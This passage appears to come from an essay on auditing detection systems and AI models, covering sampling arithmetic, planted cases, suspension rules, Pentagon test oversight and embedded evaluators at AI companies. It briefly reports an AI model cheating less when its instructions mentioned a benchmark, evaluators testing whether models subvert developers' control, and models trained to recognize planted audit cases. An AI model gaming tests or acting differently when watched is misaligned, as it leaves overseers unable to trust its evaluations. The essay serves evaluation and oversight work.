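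The 1 percent limit assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. An auditor who recognizes only 40 percent of them can conclude only that the rate is below about 2.5 percent. The list of cases also has to include those in which the system reported nothing, or the auditor will never find a missed truck. Operators should finish their reports before the auditor draws the sample, so they can't take extra care with the chosen cases. If only 100 of 10,000 strikes were made through cloud, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, so an auditor who cares about those strikes has to sample them separately.

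### Correcting machine labels with a few trusted ones

Experts make fewer mistakes than an AI grader but cannot check every case. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. The grader labels every case, experts label a random sample, and the analyst uses the difference between their labels in that sample to correct the grader's overall figure.

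In a hypothetical example, a grader reviews recordings of 10,000 claimed truck kills and accepts 72 percent of the claims. Experts then review a random 400 of the recordings without seeing the grader's labels.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 230 | 50 | 280 |
| Grader rejects | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

In this sample the grader accepted 70 percent of cases and the experts accepted 60 percent, so the grader's figure is about 10 points too high. The corrected estimate is *M* + (*H* − *m*), where *M* is the share the grader accepts among all cases, *m* is the share it accepts in the sample, and *H* is the share the experts accept in the sample. Here that is 72 + (60 − 70) = 62 percent, or about 6,200 real kills instead of 7,200.

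The margin of error is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.8 points for the experts' 400 labels alone. Without the grader, experts would have to review roughly 700 cases to get the same margin. The grader helps because it agrees with the experts in 85 percent of cases. A grader that guessed at random would make the estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving poor labels less weight.

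The method can't correct the experts' own mistakes. If they mistake brush fires for burning trucks, the final estimate will contain the same error. The correction also applies only to one version of the grader and one mix of cases, so a software update or a new season requires new expert labels.

### Planted cases and random withholding

Planted errors can test both the auditors and the people who review targets. Suppose auditors find nothing wrong in 300 real cases but catch 45 of 50 errors that testers mixed in. Their catch rate is about 90 percent, which raises the upper limit on the real error rate from 1 to 1.1 percent. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 78 percent, which would put the limit at about 1.3 percent.

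Planted cases have to look real, which is hard when testing an AI model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less in one scenario after its instructions mentioned a benchmark. Testers can get closer to real conditions by changing one detail of an old case.

Randomly withholding a system's help shows how much it adds, but a small effect takes a long trial to detect. Suppose gunship crews got sensor reports on 100 randomly chosen nights and none on another 100, and reviewers confirmed an average of 12 destroyed trucks a night with the reports and 10 without. If the nightly totals had a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error on the two-truck difference would be about 2.2 trucks, so the reports may have added nothing. Halving that margin would take 400 nights with the reports and 400 without.

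A commander could reasonably refuse to withhold warnings of an attack on his own troops. In that case, he can introduce the system at different bases in random order, so that every base eventually gets it and those still waiting serve as a comparison. People may also resist going without a tool they like. METR's second trial of AI coding tools became unreliable partly because developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

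### Rules for stopping

Managers who check results repeatedly and stop at the first good one will sometimes approve a useless system. A single test at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false success, but the chance rises to about 14 percent with five checks of the growing data and about 19 percent with ten. If the managers plan five checks and require a 1 percent level at each, the total chance stays below 5 percent.

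A rule for suspending a system needs similar arithmetic. For example, the rule might be to suspend it whenever an audit of 300 random cases finds seven or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance that the audit suspends the system |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 4% | 96% |

This rule suits an organization that can accept an error rate of 1 percent but not 4 percent. If 2 percent is too high, the organization needs a larger sample, because lowering the limit without one would suspend too many good systems. The rule should also name the person who can suspend the system, and that person's pay or promotion shouldn't depend on keeping it running.

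### Who should hold the evidence

Original recordings should go to a separate custodian as soon as the equipment makes them, while the operator keeps a working copy. The custodian logs who opens each file and which version of the software produced each result. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's core rules for buying software contain little direction on tracing models, so a program office might not keep such records unless an auditor asks for them.

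Outsiders also need a right to see the evidence. Even Nalty, writing an official Air Force history, relied on a historian in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to explain why an outsider should have access to its files. If the evidence is secret, someone with clearance who doesn't report to the operator should be able to see all of it.

The Senate examined Igloo White without that kind of access. In November 1970 the Armed Services Committee's Electronic Battlefield Subcommittee held three days of hearings, and it published the record in 1971. The witnesses were mainly officers and officials from the organizations that built or used the sensors. They brought their own evidence, including the tape of North Vietnamese soldiers chopping down a tree. The hearings made costs and claims public, but they could not establish how many trucks the bombing had destroyed. The Foreign Relations Committee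 staff made a more useful check by comparing the claims with the embassy's truck estimate.

### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress later created a permanent source of evidence, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The office dates from 1983 and reports to lawmakers every year on major weapon programs, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Unlike a committee that meets for three days, it can follow a weapon for years and press for better tests before the results come in.

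But DOT&E is part of the department whose weapons it oversees. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization that would cut its staff from 94 to 46 (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. According to sources cited in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025), the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, also helped trigger the cuts.

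The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which supports part of Hegseth's case. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that the loss of oversight extends to programs on a faster track that bypasses the traditional buying process. Troops may therefore receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

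The office still exists, but outsiders will see less of its work. Senator Warren's office (2026) complained in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth that the department had still given no analysis to justify the reorganization. Terrill (2026) reported later that month, in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, that the Pentagon was ending the public reports. The 1970 Senate subcommittee had far less technical expertise than DOT&E, but no defense secretary could cut its staff.

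### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 two leading AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but a model can cause harm earlier, during training or internal use. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the company's own monitoring works.

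Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would have "employee-like access." Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may tell readers about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto a review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

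OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months test whether models subvert their developers' control, using selected models, training data and monitoring records | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
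| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model and records of its work | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, with access to a handful of models and their written reasoning | OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
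| Goodfire | Analyzes the inner workings of models during training | It writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The terms support that criticism, but they also include useful protections: Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

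Secrecy has already limited what the public can check at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October.

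A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. On December 4, White refused on Anthropic's behalf because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne, asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's concern is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that can read it in private.

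### Evaluators who depend on the company

An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company it evaluates. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, can't deal with this pressure. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Transluce plans to use the same standard to document its working conditions.

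These gaps don't show that any particular evaluator has softened a finding, and METR did tell readers how much Anthropic had redacted. But an evaluator that refuses payment, as Transluce does, is still under pressure if the company controls its access. A stronger arrangement would have someone other than the company choose the evaluators and guarantee their access for several years, whatever they find.

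Government evaluators could provide oversight that does not rest on self-reports, but no US law yet requires AI companies to admit them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress as of December 4, 2026. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. Given the cuts at DOT&E, lawmakers who want such evaluators to last should also protect their staffing and their right to publish.

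### Cost, delay and audits that become targets

Good evaluation is expensive. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026 to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and other research. A small organization can't spend that much, but it can often afford a random audit of 300 cases.

Hegseth's complaint about delay is fair when reviewers have to approve every step. Random audits avoid most of that delay because they take place after the work. But when an action can't be undone, such as a strike, a later audit can only prevent future mistakes. Such actions need a check beforehand, even if it slows them down.

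Units and developers can also game an audit. If managers reward units for passing, the units will learn what auditors look for, and a developer could train a model on planted cases until it recognizes them. Auditors should therefore keep their cases secret and replace some of them each round. They should also occasionally run a more thorough check on a few units, to see whether units with good audit scores make fewer errors.

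Even an honest audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may not matter much if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. A suspension rule helps because managers have to decide how to respond before they know the result.

### A plan for an imaginary detection system

A forest reserve has 40 valleys, each with one road, and thieves cut down about 100 trees a year in each valley. A company offers a system that listens for loaded timber trucks and alerts rangers. It promises that no more than 1 percent of alerts will be false. Before the system starts, the reserve's director and a university write this plan:

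1. Over one year, valleys with the system should lose at least 20 fewer trees each, on average, than valleys without it.
2. A lottery assigns the system to 20 valleys, and the other 20 keep their ordinary patrols. University surveyors count the stumps in all 40, in case the thieves simply move from one valley to another.
3. All recordings go directly to the university, including those from hours without an alert.
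4. Every quarter, auditors check 300 random alerts and 300 random quiet hours. Rangers also drive 50 loaded trucks past the sensors without telling the company.
5. If auditors find seven or more false alerts among the 300, the director suspends the system until it passes a new audit.
6. If the system misses its goal after a year, the reserve stops using it.

In the first quarter, auditors find two false alerts. Then the company updates its software, and the number of alerts rises by 40 percent. The company calls this its best quarter, but the auditors find nine false alerts, and the director suspends the system. Nine false alerts in 300 is consistent with a true rate between 1.4 and 5.6 percent, so the new software is probably worse than the company promised. The company restores the old version, which passes a new audit. With four audits a year, a system with a true error rate of 1 percent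 still has about a 12 percent chance of at least one needless suspension, so the plan is to repeat the audit after a suspension instead of canceling the contract.

The remaining audits go well, and the system detects 46 of the 50 trucks in the final test. At the end of the year, the surveyors find that thieves took an average of 90 trees from each valley with the system and 95 from each valley without it. With a standard deviation of 30 trees between valleys, the margin of error on that difference is about 19 trees, so the system may have saved no trees or as many as 24 per valley. Rangers often arrived after the truck had left, according to their logs, which may partly explain the poor result.

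The company argues that its alerts were accurate and that a second year might show a clearer benefit. Both points are reasonable, but the goal was to save trees, and the plan required evidence that the system had done so. The director ends the contract and puts the money into ranger stations closer to the roads.
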